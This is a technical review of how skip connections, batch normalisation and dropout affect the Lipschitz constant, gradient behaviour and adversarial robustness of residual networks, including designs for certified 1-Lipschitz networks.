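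Invertible networks keep the Lipschitz constant of each residual branch below 1, which is a much weaker restriction than keeping the whole network's constant at 1. *Invertible ResNets for Inverse Imaging Problems* (2024) notes that each block then has a constant below 2. For a chain of 20 blocks, the bound can still be close to 2²⁰, or about a million. Engineers have to change the form of the block to keep the whole network's constant at 1.

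### Gradients that survive depth

During training, each block multiplies the gradient passing back through it by the transpose of its Jacobian, which has the same operator norm as the Jacobian. In the plain network whose blocks each have Lipschitz constant 0.1, the gradient that reaches the first layer is at most 10⁻⁵⁰ of the gradient at the output, so the first layer learns almost nothing.

Larger initial weights can prevent this in a plain ReLU network by keeping the average length of the gradients the same from layer to layer, but very deep plain networks are still hard to train. To find out why, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017, *The Shattered Gradients Problem*) studied how gradients at different inputs relate to one another.

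"The Shattered Gradients Problem" (Balduzzi et al., 2017) computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs for untrained networks with a single number as input and 200 ReLU units per layer. With one hidden layer, the slope drifted from one input to the next like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so the slope at one input gave no information about the slope at the next. The slopes of a 50-layer residual network fell between these two patterns.

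With skip connections, the gradients at two different inputs lose their correlation more slowly with depth. A ReLU passes a gradient on only if it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of each layer's units are active for any given input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. With the usual initial weights, each plain layer doubles the contribution of its active units, so it multiplies the variance of the gradient by 2·½ = 1 and the covariance between the gradients at the two inputs by 2·¼ = ½. A skip connection adds 1 to each factor, which gives 2 for the variance and 3/2 for the covariance. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, so each block with a skip connection multiplies it by 3/4, while each plain layer multiplies it by 1/2.

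The table gives their results for a depth of 100. In the normalised networks, β is a fixed number that multiplies each branch.

| Untrained network | Variance of the gradient | Correlation between gradients at two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Residual, no normalisation | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, each block's output divided by √2 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 1 | 100 | 0.1 |
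| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 |

In the first two rows, skip connections make the network far more sensitive to its input. The unnormalised residual network has far larger gradients than the plain network, and their directions are only slightly more correlated. A Lipschitz constant measures only the size of the gradients, not their correlation. The improvement in correlation that matters for training appears once normalisation or a small β shrinks the branches.

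Balduzzi and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks of up to 50 layers, all using batch normalisation. Gradients for similar images still resembled each other at 50 layers in the residual networks, but in the plain networks the resemblance quickly disappeared as depth increased.

They also found a remedy that doesn't need skip connections. They paired each ReLU with a mirrored copy and chose orthogonal initial weights that made the pair's outputs add up to a linear function. Plain networks of up to 198 layers then trained about as well as residual ones.

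### Skip connections and gradient explosion

Yang and colleagues proved that gradients grow exponentially with depth in untrained batch-normalised networks without skip connections, whatever the non-linear function. With ReLU, the squared length of the gradient grows by a factor of 1.47 per layer, or about 4 × 10¹⁶ over 100 layers. In the residual network with β = 1, the corresponding factor is about 100.

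The figure of 100 is probably somewhat low, because Balduzzi and colleagues' calculation leaves out the effect behind the factor of 1.47, which is that batch normalisation subtracts the large mean of ReLU outputs before it rescales them. Including this effect gives a rough estimate of about 400 for the residual network. The figure then grows as a power of the depth rather than exponentially.

The skip path causes the difference. A disturbance on this path bypasses the normalisation layers that would amplify it in a plain network. The variance of the signals on the path also grows from block to block, so the normalisation in each later branch divides by a larger standard deviation.

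Ioffe and Szegedy conjectured that batch normalisation might bring the singular values of each layer's Jacobian close to 1, so that layers would neither stretch nor shrink signals much. Yang and colleagues proved that in untrained plain networks, batch normalisation pushes them away from 1. A residual block whose branch has a small Lipschitz constant L does keep them close to 1, since all the singular values of its Jacobian lie between 1 − L and 1 + L.

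*Mean Field Residual Networks* (2017) applied the same kind of theory to residual networks and found that, in most of the designs it covers, information about inputs or gradients does not decay exponentially with depth. It also found that the best initial weights depend on depth, which fits the need to shrink the branches as blocks are added.

### Residual networks as steps of a differential equation

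Another explanation of why small branches help treats depth as time. *Beyond Finite Layer Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a residual block has the form

u_(n+1) = u_n + Δt·f(u_n),

which is one step of the forward Euler method, the simplest way to solve the differential equation du/dt = f(u) on a computer. The branch is the step, Δt is its length, and a deeper network takes more steps. If f has constant 1 and the network covers one unit of time in 50 steps, each branch has constant 1/50, as in the last row of the 50-block table. The limits of e and 1/e on the change in distances are the ones that hold for the differential equation itself.

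Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, use this view to ask when a residual network is stable. They write the branch as h·σ(K·y + b), where σ is the non-linear function, K the weights and h the step length. Their condition for stability is that

|1 + h·λ| ≤ 1

for every eigenvalue λ of the branch function's Jacobian before scaling by h. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. It can be a complex number, in which case the matrix rotates vectors.)

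The paper illustrates the condition with three networks. Each has two inputs, ten identical layers, h = 0.1 and the tanh function, which has slope 1 at zero. The weights have eigenvalues of 2 in the first network, −2 in the second and ±i in the third. The first network drives its inputs apart, the second pulls them towards zero, and the third rotates them. Near zero, all ten layers combined multiply small differences between inputs by up to 13 in the first network, up to 0.3 in the second and about 1.05 in the third.

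The second network meets the stability condition, but Haber and Ruthotto do not recommend it because, if it were much deeper, it would erase the differences between its inputs and gradients would vanish. They prefer the third, whose weight matrix is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. Such a matrix has no real eigenvalues other than zero, so it neither amplifies nor damps differences between inputs.

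With eigenvalues of ±i, however, the forward Euler method's error stretches small differences by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5%, at each layer. This is minor over ten layers but grows to a factor of about 145 over 1,000. Haber and Ruthotto therefore add a little damping or use a better method for the steps. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017) extends this approach to three networks that can also run backwards, which saves memory during training.

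The eigenvalue condition does not bound the Lipschitz constant, because a matrix with small eigenvalues can have a large operator norm. Suppose a block multiplies its input by the matrix with rows (0.8, 2) and (0, 0.8). Both eigenvalues are 0.8, so the block meets the condition, but it can lengthen a vector by a factor of 2.3. If the next block uses the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, the pair can lengthen a vector by a factor of 5.2. Alternating the two for 50 blocks gives a Lipschitz constant of almost 10¹⁸, although every block meets the condition.

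Haber and Ruthotto's theory excludes such cases by requiring the weights to change slowly from layer to layer, which they encourage by penalising differences between neighbouring layers. An ordinary residual network is trained without this penalty, has no explicit step length, and has nothing to keep its branches small. The differential-equation view can therefore guide the design of stable networks, but it does not establish that existing ones are stable. *Ordinary Differential Equations For Deep Learning* (2019), a review, adds that there is no clear explanation of why architectures based on better solution methods should work better, since a neural network is not usually meant to solve a particular equation.

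### How small the branches are before training

De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, calculated how much of a block's output comes from the branch when the weights are random. Without normalisation, the branch's output has the same variance as its input. The two are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the total doubles with every block. The branch therefore contributes half the variance of each block's output, at any depth.

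With batch normalisation in the branch, the branch's output has a variance of about 1 whatever its input. The variance on the skip path therefore grows by 1 per block and is about ℓ at the input of block ℓ. The branch supplies a fraction 1/(ℓ + 1) of the variance of the block's output, which is 50% in the first block, 10% in the ninth and 1% in the ninety-ninth. The branch has to scale its signals down by a factor of √ℓ to produce an output of variance 1 from an input of variance ℓ.

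De and Smith confirmed this pattern in untrained networks, including a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. They then tested whether it explains why normalised residual networks can be so deep. They removed batch normalisation and multiplied each branch by a learnable number α, a method they call SkipInit. If small branches are the reason, a small initial α should be enough to train deep networks without normalisation. The table gives the CIFAR-10 test accuracy of wide residual networks with different numbers of layers, where d is the number of residual blocks.

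| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| No normalisation, α = 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| No normalisation, block output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |
| No normalisation, α = 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| No normalisation, α = 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

Dividing each block's output by √2 stops the variance from growing but leaves the branch as large as the skip path, and the 1,000-layer network did not train. This agrees with Balduzzi and colleagues, who found that the same rescaling corrects the size of the gradients but not their correlation. Normalised networks also failed to train at large depths if the normalisation layers were on the skip path, where they do not shrink the branch relative to that path.

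These results are strong evidence that small initial branches make deep residual networks trainable, but they do not show that the networks have a small Lipschitz constant. In the 50-block table, the factor 1/√d controls typical growth, but the worst case is still 745. De and Smith note that earlier work proposed the stronger factor 1/d, which also controls the worst case, and that 1/√d is enough for training in practice.

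Small residual branches did not reproduce every benefit of batch normalisation. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network with SkipInit and added biases reached 74.9% accuracy at a batch size of 256, compared with 75.0% for the normalised network. At a batch size of 4,096, it reached only 70.8%, compared with 74.9%. De and Smith attribute this gap to the larger learning rates that batch normalisation allows, which are useful mainly with large batches.

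### How much of this survives training

Ordinary training adjusts the weights, γ and α, and doesn't keep a branch's slope at its initial value. If α starts at 0, each block initially outputs its input unchanged and so has Lipschitz constant 1, but the network can only learn by making its branches larger.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* gives the most direct evidence on trained networks. It reports the standard deviation of each layer's output on CIFAR-10, measured after batch normalisation and before the ReLU or addition. These standard deviations were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain networks, which supports the idea that residual branches stay closer to zero than ordinary layers do.

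This measurement is weak evidence about slopes, though. After batch normalisation, a channel's standard deviation over the training data is essentially |γ|, so the comparison mainly shows that residual networks learn smaller values of γ. The slope also depends on how much the data vary in the direction a unit responds to. With γ = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.001 in that direction, the output is small on typical training images, but the slope is 0.1/0.001 = 100. The comparison also does not measure the size of the branch's output relative to the signal on the skip path, and that ratio determines how close a block is to copying its input.

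Other evidence suggests branches may grow more than is useful. Kim and colleagues' networks became more accurate when weight decay on the last γ shrank each branch. In Khromov and Singh's ResNet50, both the product bound and the Jacobian lower bound were still rising late in training, so starting with small branches did not keep the constant steady.

The gradient results are also limited to the start of training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect gradients at different inputs to become more alike as a network learns, but leave open how this affects training. Yang and colleagues found that in normalised networks without skip connections, a single training step makes gradient sizes much more even across layers, unless the gradients are initially so large that the computation breaks down. Scale invariance can explain this, since a large gradient increases the norm of a layer's raw weights, which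 shrinks its later gradients. This effect does not by itself make the network less sensitive to its input.

None of these studies measures the Lipschitz constant of each branch before and after training, which would show directly whether blocks stay close to copying their input. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues still describe how Lipschitz constants change during training as an open problem.

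## Are residual networks harder to fool?

The evidence doesn't settle whether skip connections make a network harder to fool. Deep networks resist simple attacks better with skip connections than without them, but probably partly because very deep plain networks train badly. Shrinking the residual branches has not clearly improved resistance to attack. The largest studies compare residual networks with one another rather than with plain ones, and find that depth, width and block design can change accuracy under attack by several percentage points.

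### Removing the skip connections

In *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey (2020) trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 alongside copies without the skip connections, then attacked both with the single-step attack FGSM. A skip connection has no weights, so both versions had the same number of parameters.

Among sufficiently deep networks, those with skip connections were more robust, and they became more robust as they got deeper. But those without skip connections struggled to train at those depths. Among networks twice as wide, some of moderate depth were more robust without skip connections. Cazenavette and colleagues noticed that the residual versions of these networks reached zero training loss very quickly. Their weights then stopped changing during the part of training when robustness usually improves most.

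So the comparison favours skip connections mainly where the plain network is at a disadvantage in training. FGSM is also a weak attack, and a network can resist it only because its gradients are misleading. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) call the greater robustness of residual networks a "well-founded observation", but they cite only this FGSM study as support.

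Cazenavette and colleagues explain the benefit by treating all the network's weights as one large matrix. A matrix is less sensitive to noise if its columns overlap little, and skip connections lower the smallest overlap that the architecture allows. Training may not find the weights that reach this minimum.

A skip connection can also bypass just one part of a block. Huang, Lu and colleagues tested this with a squeeze-and-excitation module, which computes a multiplier for each channel from the input image. In a large, adversarially trained network, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 57.5% without the module, 56.9% with it, and 57.9% with the module and a skip connection around it.

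They suggest that the module had been suppressing or amplifying some channels too much. Its multipliers normally lie between 0 and 1, so it can silence one channel and leave another unchanged. With the skip connection, the multipliers lie between 1 and 2, so the module can change the ratio between two channels by at most a factor of two. The gain is small, but the skip connection is the only change in this comparison.

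### Shrinking the residual branch

For a fixed F, lowering h in a block that computes x + h·F(x) lowers the upper bound on how much the block can stretch distances. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust ResNet*, compared h = 0.1 with the usual h = 1. They use "robust" to mean that training is stable and that accuracy on clean test data is good after training on noisy data. They did not measure accuracy under attack.

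In that sense a small h helped. The best value was near 0.1 for networks of 110 and 218 layers, while a 20-layer network did well with anything from 0.1 to 2. Without batch normalisation, the 110-layer network failed to train in two of five runs at h = 1, and training was much more stable at h = 0.1. After training on noisy images, the 218-layer network was also more accurate on clean images with the smaller h. It may have fitted less of the noise, which is different from being hard to fool.

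The smaller factor also kept the raw weights small. In the 218-layer network, the average size of one early layer's weights over training was 51 and 106 in two runs with h = 1, but 4.5 and 4.1 with h = 0.1. But the network used batch normalisation, so the size of those raw weights is a poor guide to its sensitivity to the input.

Their theoretical argument is that a disturbance of size ε grows to at most

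ε + h·D·W

after D blocks, where W is the most that any branch's output changes. With 100 blocks, reducing h from 1 to 0.1 reduces the second term from 100·W to 10·W. But nothing in training holds W fixed. If the branch ends in batch normalisation, a tenfold increase in γ and β cancels the smaller h exactly.

Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020), in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, trained eleven 56-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them. They lowered the factor h tenfold from each network to the next, from 1 to 10⁻¹⁰. None of the networks showed any obvious robustness, and those with the smallest h hardly trained at all.

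This test could easily have missed a modest gain. The smallest perturbation changed each pixel by up to 0.1, which is about 25 out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, while most CIFAR-10 studies use 8. Chu and colleagues also made the adversarial examples on a different, smaller network, so the attack did not search for each tested network's weak points.

They recommend neural ODEs instead, which replace the stack of blocks with a differential equation and let a solver choose the step sizes. On CIFAR-10, their neural ODE kept 59.2% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack of size 8/255, while a ResNet50 fell to 0%. On MNIST, it kept 75.2% accuracy when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

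The MNIST figure is too high to be the true accuracy under attack. With perturbations that large, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and then no classifier can be right much more than 11% of the time. The attack must have missed most of the adversarial examples, so these results are poor evidence that neural ODEs are robust.

### Depth and width in adversarially trained networks

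Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, kept the skip connections and varied the network around them. They started from WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with three stages of five blocks each. They gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations on adversarial images, with pixel values changed by up to 8 out of 255.

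Networks with more parameters were not reliably more robust. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million, and networks of about 20 million differed in robustness by about 6 percentage points. The most robust network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and half the parameters of the standard network, which ranked 45th. Removing blocks from the first two stages made the network less robust. Removing blocks from the last stage made it more robust, but removing that stage altogether lowered robustness by 2 points.

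Narrowing the last stage to 40% of its usual width worked about as well as removing blocks from it. Huang, Wang and colleagues then applied this rule to other architectures, including VGG-11, which has no skip connections. The table shows the results with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Parameters (millions), before / after | Clean accuracy, before / after | Accuracy under AutoAttack, before / after |
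|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 9.2 / 5.8 | 77.8% / 77.3% | 39.8% / 40.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 / 6.0 | 86.1% / 86.0% | 50.3% / 50.5% |
| Wide residual network, 34 layers | 66.5 / 68.1 | 87.2% / 87.9% | 49.2% / 50.0% |

The residual network's row compares two networks of similar size. The second has a narrower last stage and wider early stages to make up for it. The residual network's gain under AutoAttack is 0.8 points, about the same as VGG-11's, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on skip connections. The gains were often larger under weaker attacks or with other forms of adversarial training.

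They also measured how steep the networks were. For each test image, they searched for the perturbation that changed the output most relative to the perturbation's size, then averaged these ratios. Narrowing the last stage lowered this average and made predictions more stable. Narrowing the second stage also lowered it but did not make the networks more robust, so a lower measured slope was not enough to make these networks harder to fool.

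Within each stage, the slope from the input to a block's output rose with each block. It fell at the start of each new stage, but part of that fall may be because the measure sums changes over all the entries of the output, and in these networks a new stage has half as many entries.

In their theory, wider and deeper networks have a larger upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For random weights with standard deviation s, a layer with n inputs and n outputs contributes a factor of 2·√n·s. With s = 0.1, this is 2 for a width of 100 and 4 for a width of 400. But common initialisation schemes shrink s in proportion to 1/√n, which makes the factor the same at every width. Abduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, assume weights scaled in this way and conclude that wider networks have a smaller constant. Both analyses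 concern plain networks with random weights, so they provide little evidence about trained residual networks.

Huang, Lu and colleagues trained more than 1,200 residual networks adversarially and also found that the total number of blocks or channels predicted robustness poorly. With a fixed amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones, up to a point. The researchers measured depth by the number of blocks and width by the multiples of a base channel count, each added up over the three stages. Robustness peaked when depth made up about 70% of the combined total and fell quickly above that share.

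The design of the block mattered about as much. The final block, which combines several changes including the skip connection around the squeeze-and-excitation module, gained about 3 points over the basic one. With the depth and width rules, it gave a 19-million-parameter network 54.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.8% for a standard wide residual network with 267 million parameters.

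These rules may not hold in every setting. *RobArch* (2023) found that combining design choices that were each best on their own could produce a less robust network.

### Attacks that carry over to other networks

Attackers often can't inspect the network they want to fool, so they make adversarial examples on a network of their own and hope that these transfer to the target. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, found that examples transfer better when attackers make them using more of the gradient that flows through skip connections and less of the gradient that flows through residual branches. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) extends this finding to blocks with attention layers.

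A residual network's gradient is a sum over routes from output to input, each of which crosses some branches and skips the rest. The skip connection passes signals along unchanged, so it adds no sensitivity of its own. The transfer result suggests that the sensitivities different networks share lie mostly along routes that cross few branches, including in the first layers and the final classifier. The branches seem to add sensitivities that are more specific to each network.

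The experiments measure how often adversarial examples made on one network fool another. Examples from networks with more skip connections tended to transfer better, but those networks were usually deeper as well. The results therefore don't show that skip connections make a network easier to fool.

### Vision transformers

Transformer blocks also have skip connections, around each attention layer and each fully connected part. Comparing a vision transformer with a convolutional residual network therefore tests attention against convolution, not the effect of skip connections.

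According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), Bai and colleagues (2021) compared a small transformer, DeiT-S, with a ResNet-50 of similar size. Earlier work had found transformers more robust, but when Bai and colleagues trained both models the same way, they were about equally robust to attack, so the earlier difference had come from the training.

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) finds that sensitivity is spread across an image in fairly continuous patterns in ResNet and the newer ConvNeXt and Swin, and in more fragmented patterns in the transformers ViT and XCiT. All five architectures use skip connections, so skip connections cannot explain the difference. The paper uses the patterns to rank the robustness of networks within one architecture, not to compare architectures.

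*Revisiting Transformers with Insights from Image Filtering and Boosting* (2025) proposes changing the skip connection in transformers to mix some of the original input back in at later layers. For a simplified transformer without the fully connected layers, it proves a smaller upper bound on how errors spread than the one for the standard connection. This doesn't prove that the modified network is less sensitive, because both bounds may be loose.

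### A comparison that would isolate the skip connection

An off-the-shelf plain network is a poor control because it differs from a residual one in several ways besides lacking skip connections. The first is how well it trains. Accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy, so a worse classifier looks easier to fool. In the table above, VGG-11 is 10.5 points behind DenseNet-121 under AutoAttack, but it is also 8 points behind on clean images. Of the clean images each network classifies correctly, VGG-11 still gets 51% right under attack and DenseNet-121 gets 58%, a gap of 7 points.

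Plain networks are also usually shallower than residual ones, because very deep plain networks don't train well, and the studies of residual networks show that depth by itself affects robustness. Batch normalisation affects robustness too, and standard ResNets have it while the original VGG networks don't.

A fair test would remove the skip connections from a residual network and change nothing else. Cazenavette and colleagues did this, but their deep plain networks trained badly. To avoid this problem, a test could use a depth at which both versions reach the same clean accuracy, or use the paired ReLUs and orthogonal initial weights with which Balduzzi and colleagues trained very deep plain networks. Both versions would need the same activations. Removing the skip connections from a quarter, half and then all of the blocks would also show whether robustness changes steadily as more are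 removed.

Each version should be built with and without batch normalisation, because normalisation makes gradients grow much faster with depth in untrained plain networks than in untrained residual ones. The unnormalised residual networks would need residual branches with small outputs at initialisation to train. Every network should have a clean-trained and an adversarially trained copy, since the effect of batch normalisation on robustness differs between the two kinds of training.

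The networks should then be tested with AutoAttack at several perturbation sizes, over several training runs. A useful second measure, from Huang, Wang and colleagues, is the share of images whose predicted class the attack cannot change, whether or not that class was correct, which separates stability from accuracy. Measuring the Jacobian lower bound and the margins would show whether any difference in robustness comes from a change in the network's slope.

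## Can the three components be rebuilt so that they guarantee bounded sensitivity?

Engineers can rebuild batch normalisation and skip connections so that a network's Lipschitz constant has a known upper bound. Dropout does not need rebuilding because it is off at inference. However, keeping the bound small reduces accuracy. Most networks built for certified accuracy leave out batch normalisation and use orthogonal layers, and the strongest recent one has none of the three components in its basic block.

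### Capping batch normalisation

In inference mode, the Lipschitz constant of a batch normalisation layer is the largest |γ|/σ over its channels, so a guarantee needs a limit on that ratio. Gouk and colleagues choose one cap λ for all layers. After each training step they estimate every layer's operator norm and, if it exceeds λ, scale the weights down until the norm equals λ. For batch normalisation they scale γ down in the same way, using a running average of the variance because the variance of a single batch is too noisy. A network of depth d then has a Lipschitz constant of at most λ^d.

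Suppose the cap λ is 2 and a layer has two channels with γ = 1 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The multipliers are 10 and 1, so the layer's constant is 10. The projection divides both γ by 5, which gives multipliers of 2 and 0.2. This shrinks the second channel's multiplier by four fifths, although it was already within the cap. Reducing only the first multiplier to 2 would also have met the cap.

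With λ = 2, the limit λ^d is still about a million for 20 layers, but λ = 1 can be too strict for a ReLU network. Gouk and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on a slow sine wave with small, fast ripples added. At λ = 1 the networks failed to fit even the slow wave, although the slope of a sine never exceeds 1. They suspect that the problem is in the optimisation.

Capping each layer separately also ignores how neighbouring layers offset each other. Tsuzuku and colleagues treat a convolution and the batch normalisation after it as one linear operation and bound the pair together. For the earlier example of a layer whose multipliers exactly offset its raw weights, this gives the true norm of 1 instead of 20. They estimate the joint norm with the power method, which sends a random signal forwards and backwards through the layers until it lines up with the direction they stretch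 most. One pass per training step is enough and adds about as much computation as one extra image in the batch.

They then use the bound in the training loss. For a required radius r, they add √2·r·L to the score of every wrong class, where L is the current bound for the whole network. With r = 0.1 and L = 10, the correct class must lead by more than 1.41 to still have the highest score after this addition. Batch normalisation's variance changes with every batch during training, but they found that using the inference-mode formula throughout still kept the Lipschitz constant down. The method sets no fixed cap on the constant, so the certificate depends on the bound the network has when training ends.

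In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) tried to make each batch normalisation layer exactly 1-Lipschitz by dividing its output by the largest multiplier. The networks tended to diverge or failed to train, probably because a single channel with a small standard deviation shrinks all the others. If two channels have standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, their multipliers fall from 100 and 1 to 1 and 0.01, so the second channel's signal almost disappears.

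Their remedy is to learn a cap on each layer's Lipschitz constant. If a layer's constant exceeds its cap, they reduce it to the cap. The training loss penalises the sum of the logarithms of the caps, which equals the logarithm of the product bound because they also hold every convolution at norm 1. They report lower sensitivity to attack with no loss of accuracy, but a learned cap guarantees only a finite constant, which may still be large.

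### Orthogonal layers in place of normalisation

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so signals and gradients neither explode nor vanish as they pass through a chain of such matrices, and the network doesn't need normalisation to keep them at a workable size. The product bound for the chain is 1, which is exact if there are no non-linearities. Each batch normalisation layer would multiply this bound by the largest |γ|/σ among its channels, so a single channel with a small σ could raise it far above 1. This risk and the failed training runs of Srinivas and colleagues are the best available explanation for why designers of 1-Lipschitz networks leave out batch normalisation, though no direct comparison settles the question.

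Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, describe three ways to get orthogonal weights:

- Adding a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix to the training loss. This brings the weights close to orthogonal, but not exactly, so the strict guarantee is lost.
- Computing the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2 × 2 matrix, it gives a rotation by an angle that training can change freely. The network has to evaluate and differentiate the formula at every training step.
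- Starting with orthogonal weights and changing them only by small rotations, so that they stay orthogonal throughout training.

A ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so a chain of ReLU layers shrinks the signal vector even if every weight matrix is orthogonal. Many 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use activation functions that preserve the vector's length, such as sorting values within small groups or taking the absolute value of some channels.

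In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) follow the third approach. At each training step they multiply the weights by an approximate matrix exponential, using more terms in the approximation when the update is larger. After each pass through the data, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to correct the small errors that have accumulated.

The LipNeXt paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves length only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore also replaces convolutions by shifting some channels by one position and mixing channels with orthogonal matrices. The formula for its block contains no batch normalisation, dropout or skip connection.

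### Residual blocks that never stretch

An ordinary residual block x + F(x) can double distances even if F is 1-Lipschitz. The simplest repair is to take a weighted average, a·x + (1 − a)·F(x), with a between 0 and 1. For any two inputs x and y, the triangle inequality gives

‖a(x − y) + (1 − a)(F(x) − F(y))‖ ≤ a·‖x − y‖ + (1 − a)·‖F(x) − F(y)‖.

If F is 1-Lipschitz, the right-hand side is at most a·‖x − y‖ + (1 − a)·‖x − y‖ = ‖x − y‖. The block is therefore 1-Lipschitz, and so is any chain of such blocks.

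The average can shrink distances, however. If a = ½ and F(x) = −x, the output is always zero. Setting a close to 1 limits the shrinkage. With 50 blocks and a = 49/50, each block keeps at least 96% of the distance between two inputs, so the whole chain keeps at least about 13%.

The convex potential layer, which Meunier and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the full skip connection and restricts the branch instead. It computes

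x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b).

The branch is a gradient descent step on the convex function ½·‖ReLU(Wx + b)‖². Such a step does not move two points further apart if the step size is small enough, and here the limit is 2/‖W‖².

The proof needs only one property of ReLU. Let d be the difference between two inputs and s the difference between the resulting ReLU outputs. The slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so each entry of s lies between 0 and the matching entry of Wd, and therefore ‖s‖² ≤ s·(Wd). The squared distance between the two outputs is

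‖d‖² − (4/‖W‖²)·s·(Wd) + (4/‖W‖⁴)·‖Wᵀs‖².

Since ‖Wᵀs‖² ≤ ‖W‖²·‖s‖², the last term is at most (4/‖W‖²)·s·(Wd). The middle term cancels it, so the distance cannot grow.

With a single unit, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. The branch has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the general bound for a residual block is 3. The layer's true constant is 1 because the branch's slope is either 0 or −2, and adding the skip connection's slope of 1 gives 1 or −1.

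The layer is less nonlinear if the singular values of W differ. With W = diag(1, 0.1), the second output is x₂ − 0.02·ReLU(x₂), which is almost linear. SLL, a layer that Araujo and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces 1/‖W‖² with a separate scale for each hidden unit. For this W, the outputs become −|x₁| and −|x₂|.

Brau and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to keep skip connections in 1-Lipschitz networks. Plain ReLU networks with capped norms cannot represent the absolute value without losing gradient length. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. Nobody has proved the same for functions with several outputs, the case that matters for multi-class classifiers.

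LiResNet, a 2023 design by Kai Hu, Andy Zou and colleagues, makes the residual branch linear and puts the non-linear function after the addition. The block then computes x + Wx = (I + W)x, where I is the identity matrix, and its constant is ‖I + W‖ rather than the looser bound 1 + ‖W‖. If W = −0.5·I, the constant is 0.5, while the bound gives 1.5. LiResNet estimates each block's constant with the power method and penalises the product of these constants during training, rather than forcing each block to be 1-Lipschitz.

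### Branches with several layers

The branches in convex potential layers and SLL have one inner layer, while those in ordinary ResNets have two or more. Two 2025 papers extend the guarantee to deeper branches by writing it as a condition on a matrix. For any two inputs, the squared change in the output minus L² times the squared change in the input must never be positive. That difference is a quadratic expression in the changes at each layer, and the limits on ReLU's slope add further quadratic terms. If the matrix of the combined expression has no positive eigenvalue, the block is L-Lipschitz.

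Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network*, check the eigenvalues with Gershgorin's theorem, which says that each eigenvalue is no further from some diagonal entry than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. The check is simple but too strict, because it rejects some matrices whose eigenvalues are all negative. For example, the matrix with rows (−4, 1.5) and (1.5, −1) fails because −1 + 1.5 is positive. Juston and colleagues found that the resulting constraints suppress the non-linear part of the block, which then acts like a linear map.

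Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) replace this check with a factorisation in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*. They reverse the sign of the matrix and eliminate its rows one at a time, which leaves a series of diagonal blocks. The condition holds if all the blocks are positive. In the example, they are 4 and 1 − 1.5²/4 = 0.44, so the matrix passes. The paper proves that this method can produce every set of weights that LipSDP's optimisation would accept, apart from borderline cases.

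With ReLU, the first of these blocks is L²·I − AᵀA, where A is the matrix on the skip connection. It must be positive, so a network with L = 1 has to scale the skip connection by a factor below 1, as the weighted average does. The convex potential layer avoids this because, with a single inner layer, two terms in the matrix cancel. On 121 tabular data sets, the factorised network was 3% to 13% more accurate than one made of SLL layers, but this result doesn't show how it would perform on images.

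### Dropout under a cap

Classical dropout multiplies the weights by p after training, so a cap on the stored weights becomes a tighter cap on the effective weights. To allow an effective norm of 2 at p = 0.5, Gouk and colleagues would have to set the cap to 4.

Dividing the cap by p restores the same limit, but it may not give the most accurate network, because dropout also changes how training proceeds and how much the network overfits. Gouk and colleagues therefore advise against calculating the best cap, so it has to be tuned again with dropout on. With modern dropout the limit doesn't change, but the cap may still need retuning.

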